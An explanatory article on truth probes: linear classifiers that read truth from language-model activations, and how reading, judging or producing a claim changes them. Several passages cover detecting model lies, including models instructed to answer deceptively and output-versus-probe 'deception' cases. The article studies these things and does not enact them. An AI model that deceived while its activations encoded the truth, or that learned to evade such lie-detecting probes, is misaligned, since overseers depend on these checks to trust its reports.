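# How task framing changes the representation of truth inside language models

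## How truth is read from a model's activations

A truth probe is a small, usually linear, classifier that separates true claims from false ones using a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers have built such probes since 2022. Some want to learn what a model represents about the world. Others want to detect lies, meaning cases where a model writes something false while its activations carry the information that it is false. Both uses assume that a probe measures the same thing in every context, which may not hold because a model can process the same claim while doing different tasks.

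The task frame is what a model is doing with a claim when someone reads its activations. In passive reading, a researcher gives the model a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." with no question about it. In judging, the researcher puts "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and "Answer:" after it, so that a verdict has to come next. Both wordings come from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). In producing, the sentence appears as the model's answer to a user who asked where Paris is. The model may have generated that answer itself (on-policy text), or a researcher may have written it and placed it in the model's turn (off-policy text).

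### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each token position, a vector (a long list of numbers) passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one position and one layer is an activation, which most truth probes take as input. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

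Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The city of Paris is in France", the model has not yet processed "Paris" or "France" at the word "city", so the activations there cannot show whether the claim is true. The whole claim is first available at the last token, so most researchers read the activations there, typically at the full stop. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a further reason to prefer the full stop to the last word. Activations over the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

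*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) criticizes last-token probing for assuming that the truth signal survives intact to the end of the sentence. It also found that ordinary last-token probes confidently classify fragments such as "the" and "of", which are neither true nor false. Last-token probing also complicates comparisons between task framings. A bare statement ends in a full stop and a question template ends in a colon, so the probed token changes along with the task unless researchers control for it.

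The probe itself is simple. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probability that a claim is true is

p = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training claims, and w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid, turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w until p is high for the claims labelled true and low for the rest. The vector w is then the truth direction: moving an activation along it raises the score. Each layer gets its own w, so a 32-layer model has 32 candidate truth directions and not one.

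A probe's accuracy on new claims, preferably on other topics, is a better test than its accuracy on the training claims. Training accuracy means little here because Poulis and colleagues fitted their city probes on only 1,116 statements, and a linear boundary with 4,096 weights can separate almost any labelling of so few points, including a random one. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, which attach random labels to words and measure how well the probe learns them.

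A truth direction can also be computed without fitting a probe, by subtracting the mean activation of false claims from the mean activation of true ones: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark argue for this difference of means because a probe is fitted to separate true from false statements as well as possible. If another feature overlaps with truth in activation space, the fitted direction tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference. To test this, they added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions taken from city statements and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the fitted probe 0.13. The two classified the vocabulary statements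 about equally well, so equal accuracy does not guarantee that two probes have found the same direction.

### Comparing scores and comparing probes

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true claim above a random false one. For example, a probe might give the true claims "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the false claims "Chicago is in Canada" and "Hanoi is in Poland" scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The true claim scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, all except Tokyo and Chicago, so the AUROC is 0.75. Reversing the ranking would give 0.25. An AUROC below 0.5 is called an inversion. A probe with no information about truth has an AUROC of about 0.5, so one with an AUROC of 0.05 must be ranking claims by something closely tied to truth, but in the wrong order.

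AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the claims. In the example, a cutoff at 0.5 would label just two of the four claims correctly. The distinction matters when comparing frames because a change of format can raise or lower all the scores together. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe fitted on raw text to statements inside a chat template, and reports that the offset changed but the direction did not. Such a shift leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can make a working lie detector mislabel statements because the detector needs a cutoff.

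Transfer is how well a probe fitted on one dataset or frame works on another without retraining. A second way to compare two probes is by the angle between their directions, w₁ and w₂. The cosine similarity is w₁ · w₂ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so even a modest value indicates some shared structure.

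A low cosine is harder to interpret, because two probes that look nearly unrelated by this measure may still transfer well. Activations vary along few directions (fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 in the Llama-3.3-70B data of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*), and two probes can differ greatly in all the others without changing any classification. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how much the test activations vary in each direction. Their weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

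### What a "truth" score may be tracking

A probe fitted to objective labels, such as "true" for the claim that Paris is in France, could score well by detecting the model's own verdict on each claim rather than whether the claim is true. The two can differ, as in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." The claim is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may have no verdict on it. When researchers ask a model afterwards whether its own answer is correct, its self-judgement can also differ from the answer key.

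The score could also follow the prescribed answer, the one that the instructions or the situation call for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this problem with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on those trials receive identical labels and are mathematically the same probe. Ally trials alone therefore cannot show whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer.

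Finally, a probe may track surface features of the text, most obviously how probable it is. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to their city statements. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, since the model rates "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected probable text would therefore appear to detect truth in the original statements but give inverted results on the negated ones, which is one possible explanation of why many probes fail on negated statements. As a control, they fitted probes to nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. The control probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth diverge, so the truth probes must use something more than probability. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot tell "true" from "commonly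 believed". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) summarizes a related criticism, that a probe may find truth as evaluated from a perspective other than the model's.

In most data used to train probes, a statement's truth, the model's verdict on it, the answer a helpful assistant should give and the more probable text all yield the same label, as they do for a simple affirmative statement about a well-known city. A change of frame can break this agreement. Bare text calls for no answer, but under "Is the following correct?" the model is about to output a word, and the activation at the colon before it has to carry information about that word. When the claim is the model's own, the false claims in the data are largely ones the model got wrong without noticing, so truth and the model's verdict differ more than in any other frame. The same probe could therefore read truth in one frame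 and one of the other properties in the next.

### The first truth probes

Early work mixed the task frames, mostly without treating them as a variable. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote out each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded both activations. They subtracted each group's average to remove the trace of the answer word itself, then searched for a direction whose two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ behave like those of a statement and its negation. The method, contrast-consistent search, uses no truth labels and minimises (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly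 and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. Minimising the loss finds an axis but doesn't identify which end is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one. Later critics, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) recounts, objected that the axis need not be truth, because the search can settle on some other conspicuous feature of the text. Burns and colleagues also noted that their method needs a model that "actively evaluates the truth" of its input, a condition that bears directly on task frames, and that they did not know when models do so.

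Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labeled statements that the model only reads. They trained a small neural network on activations from five topics and tested it on a sixth. At the best layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. They then tried the OPT classifier on 245 sentences that the model generated itself, an early test of transfer from reading to producing. Accuracy at the best layer fell to 64%, although the AUROC was 0.76, and moving the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.88 raised accuracy to 71%. The best layer also moved from the 20th to the 28th, and they had no explanation for this. The generated sentences were vaguer than the training ones ("Brink is a river"), so the change of frame may not explain the whole drop. Marks and Tegmark avoided this vagueness by using short, uncontroversial statements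 built from templates. In their two larger models, probes fitted only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. This is still among the better evidence for a truth direction that does not depend on topic.

Marks and Tegmark used a patching experiment to choose where to read. Patching means saving an activation from one run of a model and inserting it into another run to see whether the output changes. Their first prompt gave two city statements, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The second prompt changed only "Chicago" to "Toronto", which makes the last statement true. They saved every activation from the Toronto run, inserted them one at a time into the Chicago run, and recorded how far the model's output shifted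 from FALSE towards TRUE.

Three groups of activations had a clear effect. The first was over the name of the city and presumably encodes which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to output its label. The third was over the last word of the statement and its full stop, after the claim is complete but before the words that request a label. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model stores the truth of the statement there.

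The model was judging statements in this experiment, because the labelled examples had set that task before it reached Chicago. For the probes, Marks and Tegmark dropped the examples and gave the model bare statements, to avoid priming it to consider truth. They therefore found the location while the model was judging statements, but learned the directions while it was only reading them. Their steering tests combined the two frames by adding directions learned from bare statements to activations in a labelling prompt. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction trained on both affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. These scores are some evidence that the two frames share something, but the direction from the control text with likely and unlikely endings weakens it by scoring 0.70 and 0.54 on the same tests. Marks and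 Tegmark could not fully explain the control's scores.

Researchers still commonly read truth from a model's activations on bare statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B at the last token of bare statements, then applied this probe unchanged to 15 models. Its AUROC on 200 held-out statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. Such a probe evidently stays accurate after the model is trained a good deal further, at least as long as the frame stays the same.

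### Decoding is neither belief nor use

Even a perfect AUROC shows only that a simple readout can recover a label from the activations. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes the standard test, due to Elazar and colleagues, in which researchers find the direction with a probe, remove it from the activations, and see whether the model's performance changes.

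In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer-grained test of an existing truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from thousands. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and again by influence on the model's True/False output. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features common to both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of the features the probe weighted heavily therefore affected the model's answers, but most had little effect.

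Saying that a model believes a statement is a stronger claim still. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor, and passing a score through a sigmoid does not turn it into a degree of confidence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* allows that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if that information comes through another feature that correlates with truth.

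## Reading a claim versus being asked to judge it

Poulis and colleagues made the most direct comparison of passive reading with judging. They gave models the same statements with and without a question about them, fitted probes in each frame, and tested whether the probes fitted without the question still worked when it was present. They used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which they analysed in most detail, unless another model is named.

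### The tasks and the prompts

The statements belong to nine tasks, six factual and three arithmetic.

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | One negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | "It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and …" |
| F3 | A count over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
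| F4 | A count over five cities | As F3, with five cities in the list |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | As F4, but with a number for Germany and another for Greece |
| A1 | One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." |
| A2 | Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |
| A3 | Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." |

All six factual tasks require knowing which country a city is in, so the harder ones take more steps but don't rely on rarer facts. In the arithmetic tasks, false results differ from the correct one by at most 10, so the errors aren't obvious. Below, "simple facts" refers to F0 to F2.

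Besides the bare statement, Poulis and colleagues used four judging prompts, which all end in "Answer:" and differ in the question before the statement:

- "Is the following correct?"
- "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?"
- "Are you able to evaluate the truthfulness of the following statement?"
- "Are you able to evaluate the correctness of the following arithmetic expression?"

Poulis and colleagues fitted a new probe for every task, prompt and layer, training it on 70% of the statements and testing it on the other 30%. The probe always read the last token.

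### Different directions, partly shared information

For simple facts, the passive direction is nearly orthogonal to the judging directions, but the directions from differently worded judging prompts have high cosine similarity with one another. This similarity shows that separately fitted probes can align in 4,096 dimensions, so fitting the probes separately does not by itself explain the near-orthogonality.

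The agreement also makes it unlikely that the judging direction is tied to one answer word, since one question calls for TRUE or FALSE and the others for Yes or No. The literal answer to "Are you able to evaluate the truthfulness of the following statement?" is even "Yes" whether the statement is true or false. Either the model still treats this question as a request to judge the statement, or the direction does not depend on the word that comes next.

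A small example shows why a low cosine need not mean failed transfer. Suppose that activations vary a lot along one axis, with a standard deviation of 10, and hardly at all along two others, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probe A has a weight of 1 on the main axis and 3 on one of the quiet axes. Probe B has a weight of 1 on the main axis and 3 on the other quiet axis. Their cosine similarity is 1/10, or 0.1. But the large weights multiply numbers that barely change from claim to claim, so the two probes rank claims almost identically. The weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues allows for this by including Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

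cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

In the example it comes to 0.999. Ying and colleagues also ran simulations on five kinds of data, where the weighted cosine always explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer, while the plain cosine explained as little as 1%. Poulis and colleagues report the plain cosine, so their transfer results are the better evidence on whether the two frames share a truth signal.

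The transfer test compared each passive probe's AUROC on bare statements with its AUROC on statements inside the "Is the following correct?" prompt, leaving the probe unchanged. For F0 and F1, the AUROC falls sharply at a few layers and then recovers. For F3 to F5, the gap is steadier. Among the arithmetic tasks, A1 has the largest drop, at layer 12, and the gap narrows in later layers.

These drops probably have different causes. New probes trained in the judging frame show that the question makes arithmetic and the counting tasks readable only at later layers. The passive A1 probe may therefore fail at layer 12 because the activation at the colon does not yet carry much information about the sum in any direction. This cannot explain the drops on F0 and F1, because new probes read them about equally well in both frames. At the layers where the passive probe fails on them, the information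 is present but lies along a different direction. In later layers the passive probe works again on simple facts, so the two frames share something there despite the low cosines.

### Asking makes truth directions more alike

The question also changes how well probes transfer from one task to another within the same frame. At layer 25, a passive probe trained on A1 has an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, and the judging probe reaches 1.0. The gain is much larger for A2, where the passive probe transfers weakly and the judging probe reaches 0.96. The question about an "arithmetic expression" helps less than the other three, which is odd if any request for a verdict is enough to improve transfer. None of the questions helps with transfer to the counting tasks (F3, F4 and F5).

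The pattern is different in the Gemma models, where the question mainly improves transfer from the counting tasks to simple facts, and not from arithmetic. In both families, asking seems to change the direction and can improve transfer to simple facts. Which other tasks benefit depends on the model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, had already found a similar effect across topics. They used the final layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat to compute a difference-of-means direction for statements on each of six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. On bare statements, the directions for two different topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.46. Adding "Is the above statement correct?" after each statement raised the average to 0.79, and raised the similarity between cities and inventions from 0.25 to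 0.85.

Accuracy on unseen topics also improved, from 56% on bare statements to 75% with a question of similar meaning. All ten wordings that Zhang and colleagues tried raised accuracy, to between 69% and 77%. Some of this gain may come from the cutoff. Their simple classifier calls a statement true if the dot product of its activation with the direction is above zero, without first subtracting the average activation, so a bad offset alone could keep its accuracy near 50% on bare statements. The cosines do not have this problem, and a small neural network, which can learn its own offset, also improved, from 66% to 77%.

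Their result makes it less likely that the effect Poulis and colleagues found depends on one layer or one way of fitting probes. It also gives a practical reason to ask the model to judge claims, because a probe trained on a narrow set of claims is then more likely to work on others.

### The question and the reading position

The judging prompts add a question and also move the probe from a full stop to a colon. Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effects of these changes.

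One control kept the question but dropped "Answer:", so that the prompt again ended at the statement's full stop. The direction moved back close to the passive one. The question therefore has little effect on the direction at the full stop, even though the model has already processed it by then. Because information flows only forwards in these models, the activation at the full stop is the same whether or not "Answer:" follows. A single run on the full judging prompt therefore contains a direction close to the passive one at the full stop and the judging direction at the colon.

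The other controls keep "Answer:" and replace the question with a prefix of the same length. One prefix, "Green table running bright.", is meaningless. With this prefix, newly fitted probes begin to separate true from false at about the same layers as they do on bare statements, so extra tokens and a final colon are not enough to reproduce the judging pattern. The other prefix, "Read the following sentence.", is an instruction that requests no verdict. It shifts the truth direction and the layers at which truth becomes readable, but it does not produce the same gain in transfer between tasks.

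Much of the shift may therefore come from probing at a position where the model is about to answer. Without the cue, the direction is nearly passive. But a cue after random words has little effect, perhaps because there is no question to answer. The request to judge also improves transfer, which a generic instruction does not do. Zhang and colleagues' prompts fit this account. They contain no "Answer:", but the question comes after the statement or around it, so the model is again about to answer at the last token.

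One weakness of this account is that its controls use different measurements. The evidence for the prompt without a cue is the probe's direction, while the evidence for the random prefix is the layers at which probes become accurate and how they transfer between tasks. Two probes can become accurate at the same layer while pointing in different directions. Jayabahu recommends scoring one frozen probe in all conditions before treating differences between refitted probes as changes in representation. Applying the passive probe to the random-prefix prompt would show whether the cue alone turns the direction.

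Reading position has large effects in other work too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) moved an existing truth probe from the last token of the model's statement to the token that marks the end of its turn. The probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.90 on answers the model generated itself, but fell from 0.98 to 0.92 on a dataset designed to test whether probes confuse truth with likelihood. Poulis and colleagues use only one position per prompt in their main tests.

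### The model's own verdict

A probe at the colon may be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than whether the claim is true. Poulis and colleagues do not test for this, since they label every statement by the answer key and do not compare their probes with the models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B-Chat's verdicts with probes on its middle layer. They classified a statement as true whenever the model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", which was 62% accurate on average. The probes were 79% accurate. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the probes find more than the verdict does, because a model that leans towards one answer would also do badly by this rule, even if it gave "Yes" a somewhat higher probability for the true statements than for the false ones.

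*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) avoids this problem by ranking statements according to how strongly the model prefers "True" to "False". It covers six model families with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in a base version and a post-trained one. The prompt asks whether a statement is true or false and ends in "Answer:", where the probe reads. On varied facts, the probes of the post-trained models have AUROCs of about 0.88 to 0.95, and the models' own answers 0.83 to 0.92. (Laubrock reports these results as d′, a measure of sensitivity that converts directly to AUROC.) The probe scores only slightly higher than the answers in every family, so on ordinary facts the two contain about the same amount of information about truth.

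Probe results and model answers differ clearly on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In all six base models, a probe fitted to these statements ranks every true one above every false one. The answers of the OLMo 2 base model have an AUROC of only about 0.71, and those of the Apertus base model have an AUROC of about 0.27, which means they tend to rank false statements above true ones. Both models answer "False" to almost everything. The activation just before the answer can therefore encode whether a claim is true even when the answer does not use that information, so a probe in the judging frame is not necessarily detecting the model's verdict. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example dialogues, raised the AUROC of the answers to 0.99 in OLMo 2 and 1.0 in Apertus.

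After this fine-tuning, but not in the base models, the direction that separates true from false at the answer position coincided with the direction along which the model's decision varied. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check rather than an independent test, since the two directions have to be similar once nearly all the answers are correct. Poulis and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, so for simple facts their judging direction could well be a verdict direction. Telling a truth direction from a verdict direction would require claims that the models judge wrongly.

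Laubrock also traced where the improvement arises by patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, at one group of tokens and one layer at a time. In OLMo 2, the statement's tokens accounted for 82% of the improvement at layer 12 and none of it from layer 20 onwards. The tokens after the statement accounted for 97% at layer 16, while the final token alone accounted for most of it only from layer 20. This looks like information moving from the claim to the place where the answer forms, which would explain why, with a question, a probe at the colon can read the harder tasks only at a later layer. The route differs in Apertus, where the statement's tokens never accounted for more than 23%. The method also traces a difference between two versions of a model, which may not follow the same path as the truth signal.

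### Larger models and reasoning models

Laubrock's sample includes one reasoning model, OLMo 3 7B Think. On varied facts, its post-trained version had the lowest AUROC of the six for both the probe (0.88) and the answers (0.83). But the test measured a one-word answer given before the model could write out any reasoning, so it provides little evidence about what a probe would find after the model had reasoned.

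The evidence for larger models covers only part of the comparison. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes a Llama model with at least 56 layers, compared with 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted on raw text performed at chance on statements inside a chat template at layers 24 to 30, but close to its ceiling of about 0.98 at layer 56. This resembles the drop and recovery that Poulis and colleagues found for simple facts. However, the statements were only placed in a chat template, and the model was not asked to judge them.

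*Did you lie?* (2026) tested how much question wording matters in models as large as DeepSeek-V3.2. After giving an answer, the model was asked whether it had lied, whether it had been honest, or whether the answer was truthful. Probes trained on the activation at its yes or no had a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, respectively. No wording was best for every model. These results fit the finding that differently worded judging prompts lead to similar probes. However, similar accuracy is weaker evidence for this than similar probe directions, and here the model was judging its own answers.

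Asking might also help less in larger models. In a comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* reported that passive probes seem to generalise better in larger models, based on LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If so, a question has less to add in a large model. But Zhang and colleagues found little change in the benefit between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The question raised the accuracy of their neural-network probe on unseen topics by about 12 percentage points in the smaller model and 11 in the larger.

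## Judging an answer versus producing it

A model may produce an answer and then reject it when asked whether it is correct. Researchers call this mismatch the generator–validator gap. The gap describes models' outputs rather than their activations, but it is one reason to doubt that producing a claim and judging it rely on the same truth signal.

### Models that reject their own answers

To measure the gap, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, pair two prompts. The generator prompt asks for an answer, as in "A poodle is a kind of". The validator prompt asks about one candidate answer, as in "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" Each candidate then gets two scores:

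l_G = log( p(answer) / (1 − p(answer)) )

l_V = log( p(Yes) / p(No) )

Here p(answer) is the probability that the answer's first token immediately follows the generator prompt, and p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities that those words immediately follow the validator prompt. The gap is small if l_G and l_V correlate strongly over a large set of right and wrong candidate answers.

For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories and 0.58 on questions about synonyms. Some of that correlation arises because both scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On the category questions, the correlation was 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones.

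The model's yes-or-no answers and its sentence completions disagree in both directions. It answers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". It gives "fruit" the highest probability after "Olives are a kind of", but answers "No" to "Do you think olives are fruit?" The olive case is a real contradiction. The poodle case is weaker evidence because "dog" is also a correct completion, and all the good answers to an open question have to share the probability, so a low value for one of them doesn't show that the model would judge it false.

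More capable models still show a gap between producing an answer and judging it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had to produce something that met a criterion and then, in a new prompt, judge whether it did. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. Some models rewrote the question correctly but then picked another option. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the ten models averaged 0.89 when judging their own single examples of a concept, but 0.60 when judging their own lists of examples.

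A model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to rank candidates the same way in the validator prompt as in the generator prompt. The correlation between the two prompts on categories rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the validator's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.970 to 0.935. In a medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models repeated more of the physician-confirmed mistakes.

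### Checking a sum without recomputing it

There is some evidence of why producing an answer differs from judging one in simple arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. Each solution states its result twice, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They changed one of the two stated results to a wrong number, then used an approximate form of patching to find which connections inside the model cause it to output "invalid" instead of "valid".

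Most of these connections lie in the middle layers, at the position of the wrong number. Many involve attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Some heads, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, respond strongly when the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. These heads detect whether two written numbers match, but not whether 5 + 8 is 13.

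A model that relies on this check should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of these cases correctly, although all four models gave the correct sum every time when completing the equation themselves. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with those from a prompt where the two results differ, the model began to detect the errors. As a control, they replaced the outputs of six other heads.

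The model also computed the correct sum too late for its check to use. A linear probe could read the sum from the activations only in the higher layers, after the check had taken place. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took the layer 22 activation at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to the layer 1 activation at the second digit. This raised accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

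These models are small and add only single-digit numbers, and larger ones may check sums differently. The shortcut also needs two written results to compare. Poulis and colleagues' equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52.", state the result only once, so a model cannot judge them by matching digits. That may be one reason a question made their arithmetic claims readable only at later layers.

### When a probe and an output disagree

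On factual claims, early probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at the individual disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They sorted them by how confident the probe and the output were:

- Confabulation: the output is wrong and the probe is unsure.
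- Heterogeneity: the probe and the output do well on different questions.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, since they make no claim about intent.

Most disagreements between the outputs and the probe were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual assertions, where GPT-J's outputs were 50.4% accurate and the probe was 71.0% accurate. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and think a better one would probably change this result.

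On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each had some information the other lacked. Training explains part of the probe's advantage, because the probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers with none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

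These results make hidden knowledge look rarer than the average accuracies suggest. They do not show what the probe detects, because Liu and colleagues compared its scores only with the model's answers and the answer key, and did not ask the models to judge their own answers.

### Separating correctness from self-judgement

Lu (2026) added that step in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. The experiment uses four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) and two question sets. Math has 5,549 problems with numeric answers, and Movies has 17,856 questions of the form "Who acted as [character] in the movie [movie]?"

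For every question the model generates eight answers, with enough randomness that they differ. Lu keeps the questions that received at least one correct and one wrong answer, and picks one of each at random. The model then sees each answer again, followed by "Do you believe the answer above is correct? Answer only with Yes or No." Its probability of "Yes", relative to "No", is the self-judgement. A pair stays in the data only if this probability is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers, so that every self-judgement is clear. This gives four groups:

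| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

For instance, if a model answers 197 to "What is 14 x 14?" and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether that answer is correct, the answer belongs in group C (wrong but endorsed). Correctness and the model's judgement conflict in both group C and group B (correct but rejected). A probe for correctness should therefore score B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

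The activations come from the last token of the answer, such as the end of the number or the actor's name, in a text that does not contain the follow-up question. They therefore belong to the producing frame. If they predict the later "Yes" or "No", they contain information about the verdict before the question is asked.

#### Three directions

Lu computes every direction from the average activations of the four groups, written μ_A to μ_D:

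W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_mix compares answers that are correct and endorsed with answers that are wrong and rejected, so correctness and self-judgement change together. W_meta compares endorsed with rejected answers while correctness stays the same. W_truth compares correct with wrong answers while self-judgement stays the same. Therefore, W_mix = W_meta + W_truth. The names describe how Lu built the directions. The experiment tests whether W_truth follows the truth.

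The reasoning rests on a simple model of an activation x:

x = α·o·v_OC + β·s·v_SJ + interaction + noise

Here o is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. The vectors v_OC and v_SJ are the directions for objective correctness and self-judgement, and α and β are the sizes of the two effects. The interaction term covers any effect specific to one combination of o and s, and it cancels out of all three directions.

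Suppose that the two vectors are perpendicular axes of length 1, that α = 1 and β = 2, and that there is no interaction or noise. The group averages are then A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2). The directions are W_truth = (2, 0), W_meta = (0, 4) and W_mix = (2, 4). The scores are the dot products with W_mix:

| Answer | Activation | Score under W_mix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and endorsed | (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 |
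| Wrong but endorsed | (−1, 2) | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| Correct but rejected | (1, −2) | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Wrong and rejected | (−1, −2) | −2 − 8 = −10 |

The wrong but endorsed answer scores 12 points higher than the correct but rejected one. In general, the difference is 4β² − 4α², so W_mix follows whichever effect is larger.

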